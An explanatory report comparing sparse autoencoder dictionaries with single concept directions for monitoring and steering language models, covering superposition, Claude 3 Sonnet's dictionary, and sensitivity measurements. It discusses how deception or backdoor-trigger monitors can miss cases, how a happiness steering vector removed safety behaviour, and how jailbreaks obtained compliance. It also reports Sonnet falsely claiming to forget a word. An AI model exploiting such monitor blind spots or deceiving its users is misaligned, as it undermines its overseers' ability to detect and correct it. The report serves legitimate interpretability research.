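# Sparse autoencoder dictionaries and single concept directions: how much of a neural network must be mapped to monitor and control it

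## What each side claims, and the terms needed to follow them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. This report mostly concerns large language models, which produce text by predicting one small piece at a time. Training, not a programmer, sets the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves, so engineers can record every intermediate value in a running model and still not know what any of them stand for. People who want to detect when a model is being deceptive, or make it refuse dangerous requests more reliably, want to work on these values directly because the model's output may not reveal what produced it.

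Researchers disagree about how much of a model they must understand before they can monitor and control it. Some try to catalog nearly everything the model represents. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks the model's internal states into a very large number of simpler parts. Others choose the concepts they care about, such as honesty or harmfulness, and look for one or a few directions in the model's internal space that correspond to each concept. Both groups share a basic view of how networks store information, and much of their disagreement is about how far that view applies.

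### Activations, features and directions

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token gets a running list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a prediction of the next token. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. In GPT-2-XL, an old and fairly small model, the residual stream has 1,600 numbers per token, so an activation is a point in a 1,600-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow (a vector) from the origin to that point.

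Reading an activation one number at a time works badly in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron, meaning a single number inside a layer, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron has no single clear meaning, so researchers look instead for directions, which may involve many neurons at once.

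They hope the directions stand for features. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as a text being in Arabic or a noun being plural, whether or not any tool has found it. The term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) settled for defining features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular.

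The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about how features sit inside an activation. In its simplest form, each feature *i* has a direction *v*ᵢ and a strength *a*ᵢ, and the activation is the weighted sum

$$x = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + a_3 v_3 + \dots$$

The features can be complicated functions of the text, but the step from features to activation must be linear. Chris Olah, one of the original authors, later decided that the 2022 wording had combined two separate ideas, that a feature is one-dimensional and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. His definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) drops the one-dimensional requirement and keeps two conditions. "Composition as addition" means that when several features are present, their vectors add. "Intensity as scaling" means that a stronger presence of a feature makes its vector longer without changing its direction.

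Under this definition, a feature can have more than one dimension. If a network represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days of the week probably form one continuous shape rather than seven unrelated directions. Each point on that shape still has its own ray from the origin, and a single property fixed in advance still has a single direction. This matters a lot to people who work with a few directions.

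One reason to expect linearity is that most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of weighted sums, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step. Word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language software assigned to words, provide older evidence. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

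### Finding, reading and adding a direction

A concept direction is a single vector that a researcher takes to stand for one concept. The simplest way to get one is the difference of means. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and a model's average activation was (1, 2) on texts without anger and (4, 6) on angry texts. The difference is (3, 4), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing by 5 gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8).

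To check a new activation for anger, the researcher takes its dot product with the anger direction, (0.6, 0.8), by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The activation (2, 3) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. The calm group's average scores 2.2 and the angry group's scores 7.2. With a cut-off halfway between them, at 4.7, the researcher would class the text as not angry.

To make the model angrier, the researcher adds the direction to the activation, and a direction used this way is called a steering vector. Adding five units of it, or (3, 4), changes the activation to (5, 7) and raises the score to 3.0 + 5.6 = 8.6. The part of the activation at right angles to the anger direction doesn't change. But 8.6 is well above the average for angry texts, so the remaining layers receive a value that ordinary text might seldom or never produce. The researcher can also subtract the original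 activation's component along the direction, here 3.6 units, which leaves (−0.16, 0.12) and a score of zero.

Published methods differ in how they compute and apply the direction. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, used only one pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the result by a coefficient, and added it at a chosen layer while the model processed other text. GPT-2-XL then continued an opening about hating someone with a declaration of love. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the difference over many pairs of positive and negative examples and added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, mostly used the first principal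 component of the differences between paired activations, which is the line along which those differences vary most.

A linear probe is a classifier used only for reading. It computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant, *w·x + b*, and gives a positive result when the total is above zero. With *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = −4.7, it would reproduce the cut-off above. Usually, though, an algorithm chooses the weights to separate labelled examples as well as possible, and the resulting weight vector can point in a different direction from the difference of means. Perfect separation shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

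### Superposition

A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. If the angles may deviate slightly from 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with *n*. In superposition, a network uses these slightly overlapping directions to store more features than it has dimensions. The overlap causes interference, where one active feature looks like faint activity in the others. Features that are rarely active interfere less because they are seldom active at the same time.

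Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks trained on artificial data, where the true features were known. When a network had two dimensions for five features that were always active, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalizes to real models.

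An example with three features in a plane shows the problem. Their directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart: *d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and *d*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0) and the three readings are 2, −1 and −1. A ReLU, the standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into the correct values of 2, 0 and 0.

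If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73). The reading along each feature's direction gets 2 from that feature and −1 from the other, so it is 1, half the true value. If all three features are active with strength 2, their vectors cancel, the activation is (0, 0), and every reading is zero. The plain readings are wrong even though the representation is linear and meets both of Olah's conditions, that features add and that a feature's strength is the length of its vector. In a space of many dimensions, the overlaps can be far smaller than a half, but there are also far more features to overlap.

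Interference can also be positive. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 2 produces a reading of about 0.6 for its neighbour even when that neighbour is absent. Adding a small negative constant before the ReLU would remove this false reading, but it would also remove weak genuine ones.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the full set of overlapping directions from activations alone, with nobody naming concepts beforehand. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes a strength *f*ᵢ for each of its units, which this literature often calls features but which are better called latents, since a latent may or may not match a feature of the network:

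$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

Here *W*ₑ is a table of learned weights, and *b*_d and *b*ₑ are learned constants. The decoder gives each latent a direction *d*ᵢ of length 1 and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

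The squared term is the reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the decoder fails to rebuild. The other term is an L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the latents and so pushes most of them to zero on any given token. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. The set of directions learned in training is the dictionary.

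The plane with three directions shows why the penalty is needed. The activation (1, 1.73) equals 2*d*₁ + 2*d*₂, but it also equals 3*d*₁ + 3*d*₂ + *d*₃, because the three directions sum to zero. The total strength is 4 in the first case and 7 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, which has fewer active latents. If the dictionary lacks *d*₃ and only feature 3 is active, the readings on the two remaining directions are both negative. The ReLU sets them to zero, the decoder outputs zero, and the whole activation becomes reconstruction error.

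Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, using 8 billion activations as training data and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They deliberately chose a weak encoder, although stronger algorithms exist, because they worried that a stronger one might find features that the model itself cannot reach. In the plane above, no setting of the encoder's weights and constants returns the right strengths for all single features and all pairs. The training loss depends only on the activations, not on what the model then does with them.

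### The case for a complete list

Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. No finite set of tests can establish that, but a list of every feature might, because it would allow statements that begin with "no feature". They called this a universal quantifier over the basic units of the network's computation. They also expected such a list to expose "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had thought to test for, because an investigator could find them by reading all the entries without having guessed them beforehand.

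A footnote narrows the argument considerably. The intended safety claim is closer to "no deception feature takes part in circuits X, Y and Z", where a circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them into a computation. The claim is not "there is no deceptive-behavior feature", because a model that represents the world has to represent deception in it, for example to summarize a spy novel. Listing the features is therefore a first step, and supporting the safety claim also requires knowing how they are connected.

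*Toy Models of Superposition* gives one reason not to look only for the dangerous concept: superposition makes partial methods unsafe. Measuring how closely a new activation resembles activations from known examples of deceptive behaviour is an unreliable check for manipulation, because unrelated features can have positive dot products with one another, as in the pentagon. The resemblance may therefore result only from how the network stores features. Removing one direction can also change how the remaining features interfere with one another. If *d*₁ is removed from the plane of three, what remains of *d*₂ and *d*₃ points in opposite directions along one line, and the two features now cancel each other when both are active. The paper also rejects descriptions that hold only for a narrow range of inputs, arguing that a safety claim has to cover all the inputs a model will meet, including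 ones unlike its training data.

Bricken and colleagues add that the volume of the space of possible activations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They saw no way to search a space that large unless it breaks into parts that people can understand separately.

The argument needs four things to be true of the dictionary, and each is hard.

- It has to cover everything. A missing entry does little harm to "this model has a feature for X" and can be fatal to "no feature does X". Elhage and colleagues noted that nobody knows in advance how many features there are to list. Olah has since suggested that the rarest ones may be most of the total and practically impossible to find, and even a dictionary of 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet left gaps.
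- Its entries have to be faithful, in the sense that the model really computes with them. The alternative is a dictionary of convenient summaries produced by the training of the autoencoder.
- Its labels have to be correct, in both directions. Anthropic distinguishes specificity (when the latent is active, is the concept present?) from sensitivity (when the concept is present, is the latent active?). Researchers usually label a latent by looking at texts where it is active, which tests only specificity. A latent labelled "deception" that stays silent for half of all deceptions would pass that inspection and mislead anyone who relied on its silence.
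- Someone has to explain how the entries combine. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) starts from the same weighted sum of feature vectors and asks how a network could compose representations into something structured. A bare sum of "red", "circle", "blue" and "square" is the same whether the circle is red or blue. If a network keeps track of which is which, it does so by some means that a list of the four features leaves out.

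### The case for a few directions

The people who built steering vectors mostly began from a task. An operator who wants a less toxic chatbot, or an alarm for lying, can name the limited set of concepts involved. Zou and colleagues studied concepts including honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and memorized text, and argued that they could already address many of the safety aims of interpretability without reverse-engineering the network. They called this approach top-down. Following a school of neuroscience that explains thought by patterns across populations of neurons, they studied whole activations rather than lower-level mechanisms. They also doubted that researchers could ever finish explaining a network from the bottom up. Finding circuits takes a great deal of manual work, and some networks keep functioning after researchers delete entire layers, which is hard to explain in terms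 of circuits alone.

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of the methods that followed, divides them into reading and control, the two operations in the worked example. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) is mainly about how these vectors fail, but it acknowledges that they usually need less data than retraining, leave the model's weights unchanged and take little compute to run. It lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the concepts that researchers have found as linear directions.

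This argument has requirements of its own, and the 2023 papers contain evidence on most of them.

The operator has to name a concept before finding its direction, so the method cannot reveal a danger that nobody thought of. Finding many good directions does not show that there is nothing else to find.

The examples have to isolate the target concept. Zou and colleagues typically needed between 5 and 128 examples, and got better results when the two examples in a pair differed only in that concept. If all the honest examples are also short, the difference of means is partly a direction for shortness, and the calculation alone doesn't show this.

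The direction also has to work in new situations, and early results were encouraging. Zou and colleagues derived truthfulness directions from three different sets of examples and tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Averaged over three sizes of the LLaMA-2-Chat model, the directions identified the right answer 57 to 61 percent of the time, against 32 percent under the standard scoring of the model's own answers. A harmfulness direction in another model, Vicuna-13B, distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 90 percent accuracy, even when the instructions contained jailbreaks, wording that tricks a model into compliance. Yet the model complied with most of the harmful instructions that contained the strongest jailbreaks. The direction could detect that an instruction was harmful, but that alone did not determine whether the model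 complied. The paper concludes more generally that a direction that works for reading may not work for control.

The evidence is most mixed on side effects. Turner and colleagues reported that a "wedding" vector made GPT-2-XL better at predicting sentences about weddings and no worse on unrelated ones, and they describe their method as preserving performance on other tasks. In their own toxicity experiment, however, steering the model OPT lowered its toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised its disfluency score from 8.9 to 13.8. Both changes were small on the newer LLaMA-3. Zou and colleagues found that adding the harmfulness direction to Vicuna raised its refusal of harmful requests under the strongest jailbreak from 16 to 81 percent. It also lowered the share of harmless requests the model followed, with no jailbreak present, from 94 to 86 percent. A version that changed its push according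 to the sign of the reading did slightly better on both measures.

In the strangest result, adding a direction for happiness to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 100 percent. Anyone who had added it to make a chatbot more cheerful would have accidentally removed the model's safety training, and a test of cheerfulness would not have detected this.

### The strong and the weak hypothesis

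Lewis Smith's *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) separates two claims that people often make in the same words. The weak claim is that some or many of the features a network uses are linear, meaning that they are directions in its activation space, and the strong claim is that all or the vast majority are. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, considered the weak claim well supported and the strong one speculative. Finding many linear features is not much evidence that a network has no other kind.

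Smith also points out that the strong claim usually comes with an unstated assumption, that each direction has a single meaning a person can understand in isolation. Together, the claim and the assumption imply that a large enough catalogue of features completely describes the model, but neither implies it alone.

Several of the essay's examples challenge this. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and a network might do something similar. The counter would be a real variable, perhaps even a linear one, but it would correspond to nothing in the input or output text, so an investigator could not interpret it by inspecting the texts that activate it. A network might also store three colours and three shapes as six directions. A dictionary with spare capacity can instead learn nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, which gives a longer and worse description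 of the network.

The deeper objection is that a system can have knowledge without storing it as a variable. When a chess program ranks one move above another after searching thousands of continuations, the ranking results from the whole search, and the reason for it may not be stored anywhere in the machine. Many animals behave as though they were maximizing their number of descendants, but they do so through many separate habits, without representing that goal. If a model's deceptiveness were like this, a complete list of its features would not include it.

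Smith concludes that features remain a good tool for existence proofs, which means finding examples of something worrying, but are a doubtful basis for exhaustive guarantees. If Smith is right, the case for a complete list of features needs something close to the strong hypothesis, while the case for a few directions needs only the weak one, provided the concepts an operator cares about are linear. Even then, a concept direction would miss a goal spread across many habits, as would a dictionary.

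The strong hypothesis is hard to test. In the discussion under the essay, one reader said that current techniques may not be able to distinguish a network with non-linear features from one whose features are linear but incomprehensible to people. Smith replied that the strong hypothesis does seem to predict a true set of features on which wide enough autoencoders should converge, but that as far as Smith knew, nobody had seen this even in toy models. In a later comment, under the heading *Aren't the MLPs in a transformer straightforward examples of this?*, Smith explained that calling the weak hypothesis "well supported" meant only that people can often find fairly uncontroversial cases of a network representing something with a linear direction. That claim is compatible with some later experiments that count against linearity for particular concepts.

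### Completeness, faithfulness and usefulness

Three standards are at work in these arguments, and a method can meet one of them while failing another.

Completeness is the degree to which a description covers everything the model represents or computes. Reconstruction error measures part of it, but can make a dictionary look much better than it is. An autoencoder with one latent for every activation in its training data would reconstruct them all perfectly and explain nothing. At the other extreme, a single concept direction covers only one dimension out of 1,600 in GPT-2-XL.

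Faithfulness is the degree to which a description matches what the model does, rather than reflecting the tool or data that produced it. Zou and colleagues describe four kinds of experiment for assessing it. The weakest checks whether a direction predicts the concept on both familiar and unfamiliar data. A stronger one adds or suppresses the direction to see whether the behaviour changes. A third removes the direction to see whether the behaviour depends on it, and a fourth restores it after complete removal to see whether it alone is enough to produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues similarly require a latent's effects on later layers to fit the label it got from the texts that activate it. They leave open whether models are actually composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

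Usefulness means doing better at a practical task than simpler methods do, and that comparison is what researchers most easily leave out. The truthfulness directions did much better than the standard scoring of LLaMA-2-Chat, but Zou and colleagues also tried simply prompting the model to rate how truthful each answer was. On the 13-billion-parameter version, prompting got 50.3 percent of the questions right, and the three directions got 49.6, 53.1 and 54.2 percent.

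## How much of Claude 3 Sonnet a 34-million-feature dictionary covered

The sparse autoencoders of 2023 decomposed the activations of a one-layer transformer, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a large commercial model. Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. The paper is best known for a latent that represents the Golden Gate Bridge, but it also contains an early attempt to count what a dictionary misses.

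### Three dictionaries for one layer

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The residual stream has fewer numbers per token than the layers have internal neurons, so training took less compute. It also adds up the output of all earlier layers, so a feature that several of those layers build together can appear whole, though one that later layers help build can't. The autoencoders' training data resembled the text Sonnet had learned from, but it included no images and no conversations in Sonnet's chat format.

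The compute needed to train an autoencoder is roughly proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. In trial runs the loss fell predictably as compute increased, and the team used that trend to decide how long to train the largest dictionary. They had no direct measure of a dictionary's quality, so they relied on the loss, because dictionaries with a low loss tended to have latents that people could interpret.

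| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Alive (approx.) | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4 million | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34 million | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

About 12 million of the largest dictionary's 34 million latents were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens, and the rest were counted as dead. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token. In all three dictionaries, the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

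The last column of the table shows feature splitting, where one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. But some of the extra latents were new. The two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes, and the team found nothing related among the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary.

### The bridge and the bug

The Golden Gate Bridge latent comes from the largest dictionary. It is most active on texts that mention the bridge and weakly active on similar bridges and other tourist sights. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When Sonnet processed the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, this latent had a higher average activation than any other each time.

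To test whether the latent also affects what Sonnet writes, the team clamped it, holding its strength at a chosen value regardless of the text. When they clamped it at ten times the highest value they had observed, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

The code-error latent, from the smallest dictionary, was active when a short Python function contained the variable "rihgt" instead of "right". It responded to the same typo in two other programming languages but not in walking directions written in English. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs, so it detects more than misspellings. When the team clamped it to three times its maximum on a correct program, Sonnet predicted an error message. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum on a faulty program, Sonnet predicted the output of a correct version. In one variant Sonnet rewrote the function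 without the bug, though the team warns that this depended on details of the prompt.

These experiments are good evidence that the labels describe something the model can use. They are weaker evidence about the latents' ordinary role, because the team clamped the latents to values several times larger than any it had seen in text. They also don't show that either latent is the only one for its subject. Templeton and colleagues suspected that Sonnet has many features for different kinds of code error.

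The dictionaries also contained latents more obviously relevant to safety. The largest had latents for biological weapons, treacherous turns (betrayal after a period of apparent loyalty) and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. In one experiment, a user asked Sonnet to forget a word, and Sonnet claimed that it had, though it cannot do this. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the answer. Clamping this latent to twice its maximum activation made Sonnet reveal the word and explain that it could not forget.

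The team said they might not have thought to look for internal conflict, so finding it shows an advantage of a dictionary over a concept direction. In a few cases, they also computed a concept direction by taking a difference of means over the same handful of examples that had led them to each latent. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that most activated them, and most of the directions failed to steer the model as expected. But a handful of examples is close to the worst case for this method, and the team did not conclude that the method fails in general. They said many latents are plausibly useful for safety, but did not claim to have shown this for any of them.

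### The missing boroughs

Templeton and colleagues measured coverage by giving Sonnet a prompt that named a concept and taking the five latents most active on the prompt's last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each latent from the texts that activated it, and a human rater judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept. Under this fairly lenient standard, a latent for "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would have narrowly qualified as a latent for Feynman.

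Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, and name tens of streets in many of them. In the largest dictionary, the team found latents for about 60 percent of the 32 boroughs and could find none for the other 13 or so.

The reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that has no entry of its own, because several broader latents can identify the concept together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would identify New York City. The borough test therefore measures how many concepts have their own entry. That is still what matters to an investigator searching the entries for something dangerous, because a combination of harmless-looking entries is easy to overlook.

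The team then asked what decides whether a concept gets a latent. They took between 100 and 200 chemical elements, and similar numbers of cities, animals and foods, and counted how often each name occurred in text like the training data. Common names nearly always had a latent and rare ones mostly did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of its own latent was similar in all four categories, and it fell as the dictionary grew:

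$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

Here *N* is the number of latents that are not dead. The measured threshold was consistently slightly lower than the formula's. For the largest dictionary, the formula gives a threshold of about one occurrence in 12 million tokens. To find a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, the team would expect to need about a billion latents that are not dead. At the largest dictionary's death rate, that would require nearly 3 billion latents in total.

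The count is crude, since a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal. The autoencoders' training text was also so similar to Sonnet's that the team could not tell which one mattered for coverage. If the autoencoders' text matters most, an operator could improve coverage of, say, biological weapons by adding texts about them. That would help only with dangers somebody had already identified, and a concept direction can handle those too.

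### Dark matter and the cost of a full dictionary

Two months later, in Anthropic's July 2024 research updates, Chris Olah estimated how much was still missing. The largest dictionary, which Olah described as having 13 million features, had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops and which streets cross. Olah supposed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. Similarly, Claude could identify Olah, but no dictionary was close to having a latent for Olah.

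This is why Olah suggested that most features may be too rare to find and compared them to dark matter. The estimate assumes that each thing the model knows has its own feature. If Sonnet represents a coffee shop by combining features for coffee, a street and a neighbourhood, there may be far fewer features to find. Nobody has a count of the true features to check the estimate against.

Learning rare features also takes a lot of compute. Templeton and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder may need some fixed number of examples of each feature, in which case the training data must grow in proportion to the dictionary. Because compute depends on the number of latents multiplied by the amount of data, it would then grow with the square of the dictionary's size. A dictionary with a hundred times as many latents would need about ten thousand times as much compute, unless somebody finds a more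 efficient method. Training on the same text again is a poor substitute for training on new text. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) models the combined effect of dictionary size and the variety of the activations, using a measure of data that allows for diminishing returns from repetition.

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full list of features, even for the one layer they had studied. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more compute than training the model. They called this untenable and proposed autoencoders that save compute by running only part of the dictionary on each token, and autoencoders that learn rare features from less data.

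### When a latent stays silent

Even a concept that has a latent may go undetected. The chance of such a miss was harder to measure than specificity, the chance that the concept is present when the latent is active. To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations of each of four latents on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations scored very high, and the weak ones much lower. One outside reader noted that the Golden Gate latent's median activation was irrelevant to the bridge on this scale. A monitor can ignore weak activations to avoid such false alarms, but it will then miss more real cases.

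Measuring sensitivity, the chance that the latent is active when the concept is present, requires texts that contain the concept whether or not the latent is active on them. In the same July updates, three Anthropic researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text for each of the four concepts, scoring the concept's relevance from 0 to 10. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to test. The latents for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions were inactive on most snippets where their concept was present, including highly relevant ones. The brain-science latent was inactive on a passage about nerve fibre growth in the central nervous system, which Claude had rated 10.

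Other latents covered some of the gaps. One seemed to be active very close to the word "brain", often where the brain-science latent was not. Another, for the history of tourist attractions, was active in every snippet rated 9 or above for that subject. The researchers concluded that one latent's sensitivity doesn't show how well the whole dictionary captures a concept. But they could not find a combination of interpretable latents that accounted for all the clear instances, and they listed dark matter as one possible reason.

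Tian, Tian and Hu later got much higher figures in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), which tested dictionaries for Google's small Gemma 2 2B model. For each latent, they collected 15 texts that activated it, asked a language model to write ten similar ones, and measured sensitivity as the share of new texts that also activated it. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries with 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Human judges rated 79 percent of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their latents as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 percent of texts that had activated the latent.

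The two studies measure different things. Anthropic's researchers started from a label, such as "brain sciences", and looked for anything that fits it. Tian and colleagues started from the texts that activate a latent and asked for similar ones, which is like testing the latent against a perfect description of itself. A latent that responds only to popular books about neuroscience could do well on Tian and colleagues' test but badly on Anthropic's. People who use a dictionary to monitor a model rely on the labels, so they should expect something closer to the lower result.

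The higher figures also leave out many latents. Tian and colleagues could test only latents that were active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still responded to shortened examples. These rules excluded 79 percent of the latents in the million-latent dictionaries. In one such dictionary, 1,347 of the remaining latents scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, and 82 of these responded to half or fewer of the new texts.

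Sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow, which is a problem for anyone trying to make a dictionary complete by enlarging it. One known cause is feature absorption. If a dictionary has latents for both "math" and "algebra", the penalty on active latents favours using only the narrower one, so the "math" latent doesn't activate on algebra. A larger dictionary covers rarer concepts, but the general latents that an operator is most likely to monitor can miss more of the cases they should cover.

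An inactive "deception" latent is limited evidence that a model is being honest. Suppose a model is deceptive in 1 conversation out of 100, and the latent is never active by mistake. If the latent's sensitivity is 0.5, the chance of deception when it is inactive is about 1 in 200. With a sensitivity of 0.86, the chance is about 1 in 700. Monitoring several latents helps only if they miss different cases, and they could all miss a kind of deception that the dictionary did not learn.

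### Whether the rare features matter

Templeton and colleagues listed safety-relevant latents from both the 1-million and the 34-million dictionaries. An outside reader compared the lists and found that 7 of the 22 latents from the smaller dictionary reappeared, in some related form, among those from the larger one. This is weak evidence that the other 15 had disappeared, because the published lists were probably not exhaustive and some of the 15 may well exist in the larger dictionary. Outsiders could not search that dictionary, so they could not confirm that a larger dictionary keeps the safety-relevant entries of a smaller one, and separately trained autoencoders are known to differ in the latents they learn.

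Olah's note includes a parenthetical reply to worries about coverage, which is that rare features matter less because they are uncommon. This is clearly right for reconstructing ordinary text, since a missing feature that would be active once in a billion tokens adds almost nothing to the average error. Nobody needs a dictionary entry for every coffee shop in San Francisco to decide whether a model is safe, either.

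The argument is much weaker for rare dangers. A model that processes a trillion tokens will encounter a situation that occurs once per billion tokens about a thousand times, and some failures can do serious harm even if they happen only once. Ordinary text might almost never contain a phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour, or the technical details that separate a working biological weapon from a general discussion of one.

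A better defence is that a common feature may be enough to detect a rare danger. A model that betrays its operators in circumstances nobody has seen before may still represent the concept of betrayal, which is common in novels and news reports. Templeton and colleagues found some support for this, though they called the evidence very preliminary. Their latent for security vulnerabilities responded both to abstract discussion of vulnerabilities and to flawed code. They hoped that training a dictionary on text that discusses a danger would be enough to catch specific instances of it.

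This defence works only if the general latents respond reliably to their subjects, and the brain-science latent didn't respond to a textbook example of its subject. The defence also doesn't cover a secret trigger phrase. The dictionary's backdoor latent responds to discussions of backdoors and to pictures of hidden cameras, but that doesn't show that it would respond when a model detects its own trigger. The dictionary's training text also contained no chat-format conversations, so anything Sonnet represents only while acting as an assistant would have been very rare in that text, even if it is common in use.

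### Dictionaries since 2024

The number of latents is a poor guide to coverage if most of them are dead. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 had 16 million latents, less than half as many as Anthropic's largest. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that changes to the training method kept the dead share to 7 percent, which can otherwise reach 90 percent in very large dictionaries. That left about 15 million working latents, somewhat more than Anthropic had for Sonnet.

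Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to cover more of each model instead of making one very large dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Gemma Scope, a free collection of autoencoders for every layer of two Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) did the same for five sizes of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, and four layers of each model also have one of about a million. Gemma Scope 2 also includes tools trained on several layers at once, which may recover features spread across layers.

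If the relation Anthropic measured between concept frequency and dictionary size also holds for Gemma 3, even the million-latent dictionaries will mostly lack latents for concepts that occur less than about once in a million tokens. The published evaluations of Gemma Scope 2 don't test this. They measure how well the dictionaries reconstruct activations, how many latents are active at once, how often each latent is active and how easily a language model can explain it. None takes a list of concepts the model has learned and counts how many have a latent. McDougall and colleagues say that autoencoders completely miss some features that wider ones capture, and that measuring how much is missing, and how much it matters in practice, is an open problem.

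Such a count is easier when a model is trained on something as limited as a board game. In a 2024 report that Templeton and colleagues cite, Robert Aizi found that autoencoders recovered only 9 of 180 features describing the state of the board in Othello-GPT, a network trained on the game Othello. Even in a game, researchers can start with the wrong list of features. The first researchers to study Othello-GPT looked for features meaning "black has a piece here" or "white has a piece here", but later work showed that the network instead tracks which pieces belong to the player about to move.

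## Whether a dictionary describes the model's own computation

Counting a dictionary's missing entries assumes that its existing entries correspond to something in the model. One way to test this is to train two autoencoders that differ only in their seeds, the values used to generate their random starting weights. If the model has one true set of features and autoencoders find it, both should learn the same latents.

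### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this test on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the output of the model's sixth MLP (the part of a layer that contains its neurons), using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Latents have no natural order, so they used an algorithm to pair the latents of the two dictionaries one-to-one, maximizing the average similarity of the pairs.

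Paulo and Belrose measured the similarity of two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42 percent of the latents met this standard. In dictionaries of 131,000 latents for the larger Llama 3 8B, 30 percent did.

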